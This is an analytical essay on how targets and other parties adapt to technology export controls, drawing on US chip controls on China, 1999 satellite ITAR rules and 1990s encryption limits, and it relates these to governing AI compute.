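# How targets adapt to technology export controls, and what this means for AI safety

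## What is a technology denial regime, and how can its targets respond?

A technology denial regime is a set of export controls and related rules that one or more governments use to try to keep a technology from particular countries, firms or other users, known as targets. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran such a regime against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee whose workings stayed largely hidden from the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Narrower regimes followed for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. The nuclear regime grew out of India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both intended for peaceful purposes, according to Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026). Since October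 2022, the most closely watched case has been the US effort to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, largely because AI developers need such chips in great numbers.

Export controls and trade sanctions have different purposes. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, trade sanctions seek a specific change in the target's behaviour. A denial regime can succeed without such a change if the target goes without the item or gets it late. Which of these counts as success depends on what the government wanted. Goswami lists aims ranging from outright long-term denial to a short delay that brings a country to the bargaining table. If a rival builds its own version after eight years, the first aim has failed, but the second may not have.

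### How a control works

The United States has two main export-control rulebooks. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms, defined as anything on the US Munitions List, and "defense services", which include training a foreigner to repair a listed item, according to the University of South Florida's *Export Controls* glossary. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are less strict and cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Which rulebook applies can matter a great deal commercially. Foreign satellite makers came to advertise "ITAR-free" products, and until 1996 the State Department classed encryption as a "defense article", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts.

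A company that wants to ship a chip abroad under the EAR looks it up on the Commerce Control List, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a license requirement, the company must apply to BIS, which may refuse. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides controls along the same lines into list-based, end-user and end-use controls, and adds a fourth kind for services. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license.

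The rules also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, a foreign product is generally exempt if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of the few countries under the tightest restrictions. So a German machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American parts could normally go to China without falling under the EAR. BIS has removed that allowance for certain chipmaking machines, and a single listed American chip can be enough to bring one under the EAR. Another rule covers some foreign goods that have no American parts but were made using specified US technology or software. Published information and software mostly fall outside the EAR, though encryption source code in electronic form does not.

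In AI, governments have mainly tried to control compute, the processing power that developers use to build and run models. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is better suited to control than data or algorithms: big training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect, sellers can withhold chips, and regulators can count operations. These properties also appeal to people who want governments to be able to slow or inspect dangerous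 AI development, so adaptation to chip controls matters for safety as well as for trade and defense.

### What targets do, and what everyone else does

The simplest response is circumvention, which means getting the controlled item anyway. Some buyers use intermediaries and shell companies, some rent chips in data centers abroad, and some buy early. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, stockpiled several years' worth of US chips before the US government closed the gaps in its rules, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

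Substitution means making or buying an alternative. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* divides it into "design out", where a firm finds another source for the same kind of part, and "design around", where it develops a technology that doesn't need the part. For example, the United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou.

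A target can also economize, getting the same result with less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently.

A target can also change its strategy so that the missing item matters less. A firm may move into other products or find another way to earn money, and an army may plan around weapons it can equip by itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that after the United States restricted a group of goods with military uses in 2007, Chinese firms that had imported them filed 41.6 percent more patent applications in fields unrelated to those goods.

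Retaliation differs from other responses because it tries to change the controlling government's policy and does not add to the target's supply. In 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths that threatened to shut down the US car industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US then rolled back tariffs and narrowed certain proposed export restrictions. China was also responding to the tariffs, so the episode is not a clean example of retaliation against export controls.

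The controlling country's own firms also adapt, because the controls take away their customers. After October 2022, Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, kept selling to China by offering slightly weaker chips that the rules allowed. Allen and Goldston report that BIS later judged these chips to give "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Firms without such a product do worse. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that US suppliers stopped selling to the restricted Chinese firms, as the government intended, but struggled to find new buyers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value.

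Allies can either join the control or sell to the target themselves. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the Biden administration spent months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools so that China could not shift its orders to Dutch and Japanese companies. Allies may also worry about being cut off themselves. Europe paid for Galileo, its alternative to GPS, even though the United States, which ran GPS, had been its ally for decades.

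### Chokepoints and exit

The standard explanation of why friends adapt as well as rivals comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who named the underlying practice weaponized interdependence. Firms tend to connect to whichever bank, exchange or platform already has the most connections, because that is cheapest, so business comes to run through a few hubs, most of them in rich democracies and above all in the United States. Nobody designed this for political use. But a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), if its domestic institutions allow it to. In their account, the United States could collect internet traffic through its companies but had no legal means to order those companies to cut off whole countries.

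A chokepoint requires a near-monopoly. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent and China's share of rare-earth refining at roughly 90 percent. Farrell and Newman give oil as a counterexample because it trades in too many places for any one state to close the market. When several countries hold parts of a supply chain, they have to act together, so Goswami rates regimes on two scales, control of the supply chain and cooperation among suppliers. Nuclear technology scores high on both, and 1990s encryption scores low on both.

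Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it. A country stays in a network while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which include the risk of being cut off. Before any cutoff, that risk is speculative, and a second-best domestic alternative looks like a waste of money. Afterwards, every user can reassess the risk, including users the government did not intend to target. Farrell and Newman point to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that Washington barred from buying American chips in April 2018. The decision appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its overall dependence on foreign chipmakers. In Russia's case, a threat was enough. When Western politicians talked of shutting Russian banks out of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, President Putin spoke of countries setting up alternative payment systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by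 necessity* that coercion encourages countries to leave a network, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

That theory explains more about why states try to leave than about whether they succeed. Farrell and Newman stress that hubs are hard to displace because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once, and they decline to predict which strategies rivals will choose. They think rapid change is more likely to come from US allies defecting, because Western European states either control important hubs already or could credibly build their own.

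### Foreseen and unforeseen responses

Governments that impose export controls may foresee responses they don't want. Before the 2007 rule took effect, BIS reviewed its draft list of 77 product categories for military usefulness, the extent of US exports, and whether buyers could get the item from other countries. It then dropped 18 of them. By checking for other suppliers, BIS was already considering substitution. Critics also argued that China would buy elsewhere or learn to make the goods itself, and that the rule would drive Chinese innovation. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described chip controls as "speed bumps", according to PhoneArena's *U.S. Commerce Secretary calls chip sanctions against China "a fool's errand"*. The remark suggests that officials accepted that China would eventually make progress despite the controls, but she made it two years after the main controls,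 so it can't show what they expected in 2022.

Allowing Nvidia's slightly weaker chips looks more like a miscalculation. BIS widened the rule after a year to cover them, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces gaps of this kind partly to officials' reliance on fixed technical criteria. Officials had said they would update the controls annually, so they presumably expected some leakage, but they seem less likely to have expected the permitted chips to be nearly as good for training. This matters for judging policy because a government can weigh a response against the benefits in advance only if it foresees that response, and otherwise it misjudges the policy.

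### Four tests of cause

Many things that happen after a control would have happened anyway. Four questions help to distinguish them from responses to the control. Did the action begin after either the control itself or the point when the target had reason to expect one? Did similar actors who were not under the control behave differently? What reasons did the actors give? What was already under way?

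The study of the 2007 rule by Liu and colleagues is about as good as the evidence on timing and comparison gets. They took Chinese firms that had imported goods on the final list and compared them with firms that had imported only the goods BIS dropped. In simplified form the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ is the average for the firms under control and $C$ the average for the comparison firms. Anything that hit both groups alike, such as a recession, cancels out. By this measure the value of the controlled goods that firms imported from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among the Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

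However, the two groups were not split at random, because BIS chose what to drop partly on military relevance. Semiconductors were prominent among the goods that stayed on the list, and a 2006 Chinese government plan had already called for self-sufficiency in them. If that plan favored the controlled firms, it caused some of the gain. Liu and colleagues repeat the analysis with matched firms and with a second statistical method. This helps, but matching can't easily remove the effect of a policy aimed at one group of products. I still expect most readers to find this study more persuasive than any before-and-after comparison.

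*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers copied code repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four US policy dates, and compares repositories related to language models with all others. A gap between the two groups could open even if the policies had no effect, because interest in language models was climbing steeply for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT, for instance, came out less than eight weeks after the controls of October 2022.

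Targets act on expectations, so they may respond before any control applies to them. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese chipmaker, began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people working on it full time across the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to the company then, as CSIS points out, but the company had seen what happened to ZTE. An analysis that begins with the first control on the company itself would miss the connection between US controls and the campaign.

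Stated reasons can supply that link. In May 2018 Pony Ma, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said publicly that the ZTE affair had shown how little China's advanced mobile payments were worth without chips and operating systems. Such statements are evidence of motive, although executives also have reason to echo a government that favors self-reliance. According to CSIS, the controls clearly increased the desire for domestic suppliers, but progress toward getting them depends on many other factors.

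Finally, Beijing wanted many of these things before the controls. Its 2015 industrial roadmap, which came three years before the ZTE decision, set a target of 50 percent domestic equipment for one older generation of chipmaking by 2020. A control may still speed up work that was already planned or raise its budget, so the effect to measure is the change in pace.

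## Did US satellite controls create foreign competitors?

US export controls didn't create Europe's satellite makers, which were selling satellites well before the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons in 1999. The controls probably did send some orders to Europe, and they gave European firms a reason to replace particular American components. But much of the market share that American manufacturers lost seems to have other causes. The usual account attributes the loss, about a third of their share, to European companies answering the controls with satellites free of American parts. That account has made satellites a common example of an export control that hurt the country imposing it.

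### From one rulebook to the other and back

From 1976, the United States generally regulated commercial satellites as arms, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020), a paper for CSIS. No other country did so, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. In 1992 the State Department transferred control of some communications satellites to the Commerce Department but kept control of those with militarily useful features, such as resistance to jamming. In March 1996 President Clinton ordered the rest transferred too, which put them under the EAR instead of the stricter ITAR.

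A month before that order, a Chinese Long March rocket had failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Another Long March had failed in January 1995 while carrying a satellite from Hughes, also an American company. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before anyone insured more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes. No US officials took part. The Commerce Department thought its license covered the resulting analysis. *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (Mahon, 2008) explains that the State Department objected that China could use the information to improve its ballistic missiles. The Pentagon concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause of the Intelsat failure. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million, and Boeing, which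 had bought Hughes, agreed to pay $32 million.

The violation mainly concerned rockets, but Congress tightened the rules on satellites. A 1998 defense law put commercial satellites and their parts back under ITAR from March 15, 1999. The law passed before the Cox Report, the 1999 report of a congressional investigation into technology transfers to China, though many accounts credit that report with the change.

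ITAR also burdened foreign satellite makers because, unlike the EAR, it has no allowance for a small share of American content. *ITAR Reform*, by the law firm Milbank, explains that one listed part brings the whole foreign product under US control. A French satellite with one such part needed US permission to leave France, and the US government would not let it go to China, even for launch. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building communications satellites without these parts. A Chinese rocket carried the first of these "ITAR-free" satellites on April 12, 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

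By then American industry was lobbying hard against the 1999 rules. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that two types of satellite were "not purely defense-related" and need not stay under ITAR. Congress allowed the change, and in May 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) set out the Commerce Department controls that would replace ITAR for those satellites. The ban on exports to China stayed, even for minor American parts inside foreign satellites.

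### The case that the controls backfired

Most of the numbers in this debate come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which combined market data with a compulsory survey run by BIS. The US share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. World revenue stayed at roughly $10 billion a year, so foreign makers gained about as much as American makers lost.

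BIS sent the survey to 274 companies and business units, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, but it equaled about a sixth of its foreign sales. Only about 1 percent of applications were refused outright, and companies mostly blamed delay. A company needed a separate agreement from the State Department before discussing technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

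The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) was a second, much larger survey. Of 3,780 organizations that replied, 995 exported space products under the controls. Respondents estimated their lost sales for 2009–12 at between $988 million and $2 billion. More than 200 said the rules had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products, and 128 said the rules had helped create a foreign company or product line that competed with their own. One very small company wrote that European and Japanese firms were licensing its technology and building their own thrusters because the company had such trouble selling abroad.

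The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006) reports that the Arab operator Arabsat, a regular Lockheed Martin customer, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US controls and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli companies. China also put more effort into its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The essay estimates that US makers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion in orders, including $1.5 billion to $3 billion from China. Unlike the lost Canadian sales, the lost Chinese sales were an intended result, since keeping satellites from China was part of the policy.

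The surveys are weak evidence because they asked companies that wanted looser rules how much the existing rules had cost them, and nobody can audit lost sales. The losses reported in the 2007 survey come to $588 million a year across all space products. Average annual US revenue from satellite manufacturing was about $2.4 billion lower in 2002–06 than in 1996–98, so even if the reported losses are accurate, they would account for only about a quarter of the fall. The real losses could be a good deal higher, because the survey left out contracts that companies never tried to win.

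### What the market-share figures measure

Hoffner mainly criticizes the market-share comparison. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, and a customer usually orders it at least two or three years before that. The 63 percent figure for 1996–98 therefore mostly reflects orders from before Clinton's transfer. The State Department still controlled many communications satellites then, although Hoffner doesn't mention the ones it had released in 1992. So the figure is weak evidence of how American companies did under the looser rules.

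The launches in between, in 1999–2001, are more informative because customers probably ordered most of those satellites while Commerce was still in charge. US makers earned 52 percent of the revenue from those launches, and their share then fell to 42 percent in 2002–06. So about half of the decline, 11 points, came before many orders placed under the 1999 rules could have affected the data. Some buyers may have seen the change coming in 1998, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop that large.

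The telecommunications bust also reduced the US share. In the late 1990s Iridium and Globalstar launched large groups of mostly American-made satellites into low orbits. Both companies went bankrupt, and a third, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. With these projects finished or abandoned, the US share would have fallen under any export rules. The 2007 assessment also gives a separate count that leaves out these low-orbit networks and covers only satellites in geosynchronous orbit, the high orbit that large communications satellites use. By that count the US share fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 19 for all commercial communications satellites.

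Orders are a better guide to timing than launches because they show what customers chose under the rules at the time. US companies won about 80 percent of commercial communications satellite orders in the late 1990s and about 50 percent in 2000, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*. I think this is the best evidence that the controls backfired, since the drop came within two years of the transfer. But the 2000 figure is based on a small number of orders, in the year the technology boom ended. In 2015, after the rules had loosened, US manufacturers won 11 of 17 such orders, according to *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*, though with so few orders, each one changes the share by about six percentage points.

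The published figures differ mainly because they count different things:

| What is counted | US share before or around the change | US share afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
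| The same, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | The Space Review |
| Commercial communications satellites ordered | about 80% (late 1990s) | about 50% (2000) | Freethink |

The 41 percent in the usual account is the figure in the first row when 2006 is excluded. A 43 percent share reported by a trade group, the Satellite Industry Association (2015), isn't comparable with any of these figures because it covers the whole satellite industry, including services such as satellite television.

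According to Hoffner, US makers took 69 percent of manufacturing revenue in 2013, more than in the late 1990s, even though ITAR still applied. The controls had therefore not shut American companies out permanently, and studies whose data ended around 2006 missed the recovery. But the revenue series includes government satellites, which the US government buys from American makers whatever the export rules are. A few expensive military launches could raise the US share even if no foreign customers came back. The trade magazine Via Satellite reported in September 2011 that the US share was just above 50 percent.

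No one seems to have published a reply to Hoffner, but later data give another reason not to rely on a single year. The US share of manufacturing revenue was 69 percent again in 2024, up by half from the year before, according to New Space Economy. In 2025 it was 47 percent, according to the Satellite Industry Association (2026). Export rules can't plausibly explain a rise and fall of that size in three years. American firms built 83 percent of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025, so the US share also depends heavily on whether one counts satellites or revenue.

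### How much did ITAR-free satellites matter?

Alcatel's share of the market rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, and an essay in The Space Review names the company as the greatest beneficiary of US policy. ITAR-free satellites don't explain the increase very well, because the first one flew in 2005. If the share refers to revenue, which the industry books at launch, those satellites contributed nothing to the increase. The French state also owned part of Alcatel, and the essay calls for more research on what difference that made.

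The satellites may not have been free of American parts either. Hoffner reports that a State Department investigation found US components in the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable ITAR-free model. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sent parts to its maker, Thales Alenia Space, without export licenses, and later paid fines. Some of the apparent substitution was therefore circumvention, whether or not Thales knew it. By 2013 the company had dropped its ITAR-free line.

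This suggests that American components were hard to do without. Colin Paynter of Astrium, a foreign competitor, told Via Satellite in 2011 that ITAR-free products were "a niche" and that giving up US parts would mean a trade-off in quality. Yet Astrium had won the Arabsat and Telesat orders. If it was using American components then as well, those buyers wanted a main contractor that didn't need Washington's approval for every technical conversation, rather than a complete escape from ITAR. Hoffner treats the small number of ITAR-free satellites as a sign that the controls did little damage, but that number doesn't include orders of this kind.

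The evidence of substitution is better for components. After a study of ITAR's effects, the European Space Agency reportedly had a star tracker redesigned to use French parts instead of American ones. A star tracker works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. Two British companies, Marotta and Surrey Satellite Technology, advertised ITAR-free propulsion equipment. In the 2007 survey, 44 percent of American subcontractors reported some effect from ITAR-free products, compared with 31 percent of the main contractors. Small suppliers also spent nearly 8 percent of their foreign sales on complying with export controls, while main contractors spent about 1 percent. It makes sense that the damage was worse further down the supply chain, because a European manufacturer can replace a star tracker much more easily than an operator can replace the company that builds its satellites.

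Under the previous section's tests of cause, the biggest gap in these sources is that none has a proper comparison group. American rockets offer a rough one, because the State Department controlled them throughout and the 1999 transfer did not change their status. Their share of the international commercial launch market still fell from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–06, mainly because of price competition and the end of the low-orbit projects. American space companies were evidently losing market share for reasons other than the transfer. European governments were also investing directly in commercial satellite manufacturing, and many US firms complained of "buy European" policies, though some of those preferences were reactions to ITAR.

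My guess is that the 1999 rules account for less than half of the fall in market share. The lost Chinese orders are the easiest losses to attribute to US policy, followed by a few orders from friendly countries and the replacement of some components. Hoffner is right that the market-share argument was overstated, but the controls may still have done harm, and Hoffner accepts that licensing costs held back the commercial market. These figures also don't show whether the controls protected American security, and a country might reasonably accept some lost sales to keep missile know-how from a rival.

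### Satellite navigation

With Galileo and BeiDou, Europe and China were responding to the risk that the United States might withhold the civilian GPS signal, not to an export ban. Anyone with a receiver could use that signal for free. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000, and Europe went ahead with Galileo. Both projects continued after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in May 2000.

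Hoffner cites both systems as evidence that Europe and China were building up their space industries regardless of US export controls. That is a fair point about ITAR, but they may still have worried about American power over technology they used. The fear of losing GPS is best seen as one motive among several, and its weight is hard to judge because both projects also promised jobs and technical benefits for other industries, which Hoffner lists alongside national security.

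The government-backed substitutes outlasted the commercial one. Alcatel and its successor could not keep the product line going because too few customers would pay to avoid American parts. Governments could keep funding Galileo and BeiDou for the sake of an independent signal, even while the American one was free.

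## Did encryption export controls keep strong encryption from spreading?

US export controls in the 1990s could not stop a determined buyer from getting strong encryption, but they probably delayed its use by everyone else. By 1999, companies in 35 other countries were making encryption products. But most people used whatever came with their browser or word processor, and the American companies that dominated those markets often shipped weak encryption so they could sell one version everywhere. US intelligence agencies wanted that delay, but the controls also harmed the US, because some of the weak settings stayed in web software until 2015.

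### What the rules allowed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits (0s and 1s), can read it. Until 1983 an American company needed a separate State Department license for each export of cryptography. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, describes two purposes of the controls, which were to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that eavesdropping would become harder in the long run whatever they did.

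In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the software industry on quick export approval for mass-market programs with keys of no more than 40 bits. Such programs often use a second, longer kind of key to exchange the first safely, and the rules limited these longer keys to 512 bits. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

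An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, which is known as a brute-force search. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536.$$

In January 1996 an MIT student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The times below are for a full search at that speed. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through.

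| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When US companies could export it widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years | 1996 with conditions, 1998 without them |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | 2000 |

Many computers working together can break keys much faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, one 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours in January 1997, and a 56-bit key was broken later that year. Nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key. A thousandfold increase in speed makes up for only about ten extra bits of key length, so 128-bit keys were safe from this kind of attack.

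The Clinton administration put conditions on 56-bit exports because it wanted police and intelligence agencies to keep their access to messages. In 1993 it had promoted Clipper, an encryption chip with 80-bit keys, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys and few companies wanted it. The administration then tried to use the export rules as an incentive. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop key recovery within two years. In key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key, which officials can demand with legal authority. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. By the time the administration dropped the condition in 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts, customers around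 the world wanted 128-bit keys.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

These limits relied on encryption coming from companies that would apply for licenses. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's human-readable source code as a printed book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government didn't challenge the book, so a reader abroad could buy it and scan it to get software that the publisher would have needed a license to email. By 1999 a computer magazine on sale at a French newsstand included PGP on a free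 disc.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the code online without a license, and won in the district court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. But a month later the Justice Department told senators that the rules still applied in full, even to Bernstein's own software. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The panel never did, and the new export rules of 2000 let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide.

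Other courts disagreed with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service, their rulings generally depended on whether judges saw source code mainly as expression or mainly as a working tool. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may require a license to publish code, and the question could come up again over publishing the weights of AI models.

### Did the controls create foreign competitors?

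The best-known evidence that encryption spread despite the controls is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999). They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with keys much longer than 56 bits. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

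Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group lobbying against the controls, helped pay for the survey, and its lead author presented the results to a Senate committee on the day of publication. These ties are a reason for caution, but the survey's method matters more. The team spent three weeks adding to a database that a security company had kept since 1993. They posted requests on mailing lists and read trade magazines, but found most of the new products by searching the web.

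A search like that can't easily distinguish a new product from one that the earlier researchers missed. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the team found five products from a single company, Seguridata, which had existed since 1996. Some may have been on sale before the previous count. The survey also has no figures for sales or users, so it counts every product equally, however many people use it.

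The survey is even weaker evidence of what the controls caused. The internet was growing quickly and would have increased demand for encryption under any rules. A count of new American products over the same 17 months would have given some comparison, but the team didn't update the American part of the database, which they expected had also grown. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that the expertise was already available in many countries, so the technology was not "slipping away from the United States". When the US government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

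The foreign companies' advertising is better evidence. Cybernetica of Estonia promised long keys and no export restrictions. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program called WebSecure that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers, and told customers they needed it because US rules limited the export versions to 40 bits. Baltimore would have had little reason to make WebSecure if the browsers had come with strong encryption.

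Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, built a much larger business in the same way. German banks wanted to offer online banking, but the Netscape and Microsoft browsers available to them had only export-strength encryption. The American exemption for banking covered only products intended solely for financial transactions, which excluded general-purpose browsers. Brokat sold software that added 128-bit encryption to a customer's session. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to a federal advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue.

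That last figure worried the committee because Brokat had used the missing encryption to enter a market and then sold its customers many other things. By the tests of cause used earlier in this history, Brokat is a strong case. It started after the 40-bit rule, sold exactly what the rule withheld, and blamed US export restrictions for weak browsers in its advertising. European banks would have bought online banking software anyway, so the controls better explain why Brokat could win the business than why the business existed. One successful company is also not enough to show how common such cases were.

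Some American companies also adapted, by financing or buying foreign encryption companies and keeping the engineers abroad, so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. RSA Data Security, which owned the algorithms in the 40-bit agreement, announced a partnership in 1996 to fund Chinese government scientists who would write new encryption software. The National Research Council listed this among the legal ways around the controls. In January 1999 India's defense research organization warned that American encryption exports were too weak to rely on, and another Indian agency replied that it might require the country's financial institutions to buy Indian security software.

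### Availability and everyday use

The Commerce Department and the NSA had studied the same market a few years earlier and found American companies still dominant. Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, summarized the results for the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996). Almost all general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, were American and had few serious foreign competitors. Customers chose a spreadsheet for its spreadsheet features and took whatever encryption came with it. But in specialized security software, American companies faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel.

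Both findings can be true, because there could be many specialized foreign products while American companies still controlled the programs that most people used. But the government study had its own problems. The NSA, which benefited from the controls, tested 28 foreign products and concluded that some were less secure than advertised. Only 36 of about 200 companies answered the questionnaire on lost business, a response Reinsch called disappointing, so the study couldn't reliably measure the harm to industry.

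The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) wrote in *International Cryptography* that officials first argued that there were no foreign products, then changed their argument once researchers had found hundreds, saying that the products were bad. The National Research Council did find serious flaws when it read the brochures and manuals of several foreign products. One British program accepted a one-character key, which makes the strength of the algorithm almost irrelevant. But the council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be about the same.

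The government had a better argument than quality, because an eavesdropper collecting messages in bulk cares mainly about how many of them are encrypted at all. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If few messages are encrypted, they stand out and the equipment can record them all, but if many are, even 40-bit encryption would fill the eavesdropper's disks and frustrate the search. The NSA therefore gained a great deal from software that left encryption out or made it inconvenient, even if anyone who cared could download PGP.

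On this measure, the controls seem to have worked for a while. The National Research Council concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the rules limited the encryption in their products, and very few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software. Three years later, NSA deputy director Barbara McNamara testified that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that foreign products were often less widely used than people reported (Senate Commerce Committee, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 1999).

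People may not have wanted encryption. The National Research Council noted that Americans hardly used it either, though they could legally use any strength, and attributed low use abroad to some mixture of indifference and export controls. But the American market is an imperfect comparison, because the controls also weakened the products companies sold there.

Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau opposed the export controls, but judged that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This is stronger evidence than the NSA's own testimony because they had reasons to call the policy a failure. Diffie had helped invent the public-key methods that secure internet commerce, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a company that wanted to export. Their judgment applies to ordinary users but not to the most important targets, since major powers had long used encryption they made themselves.

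### Why the government gave up

The policy lost support as the internet made encryption necessary for ordinary business. Senator John Kerry had hoped that the controls could shape demand abroad, but he told the June 1999 hearing that he had changed his mind, and read out figures from the new survey. Five House committees approved versions of a bill to loosen the rules. In September the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep control of the details.

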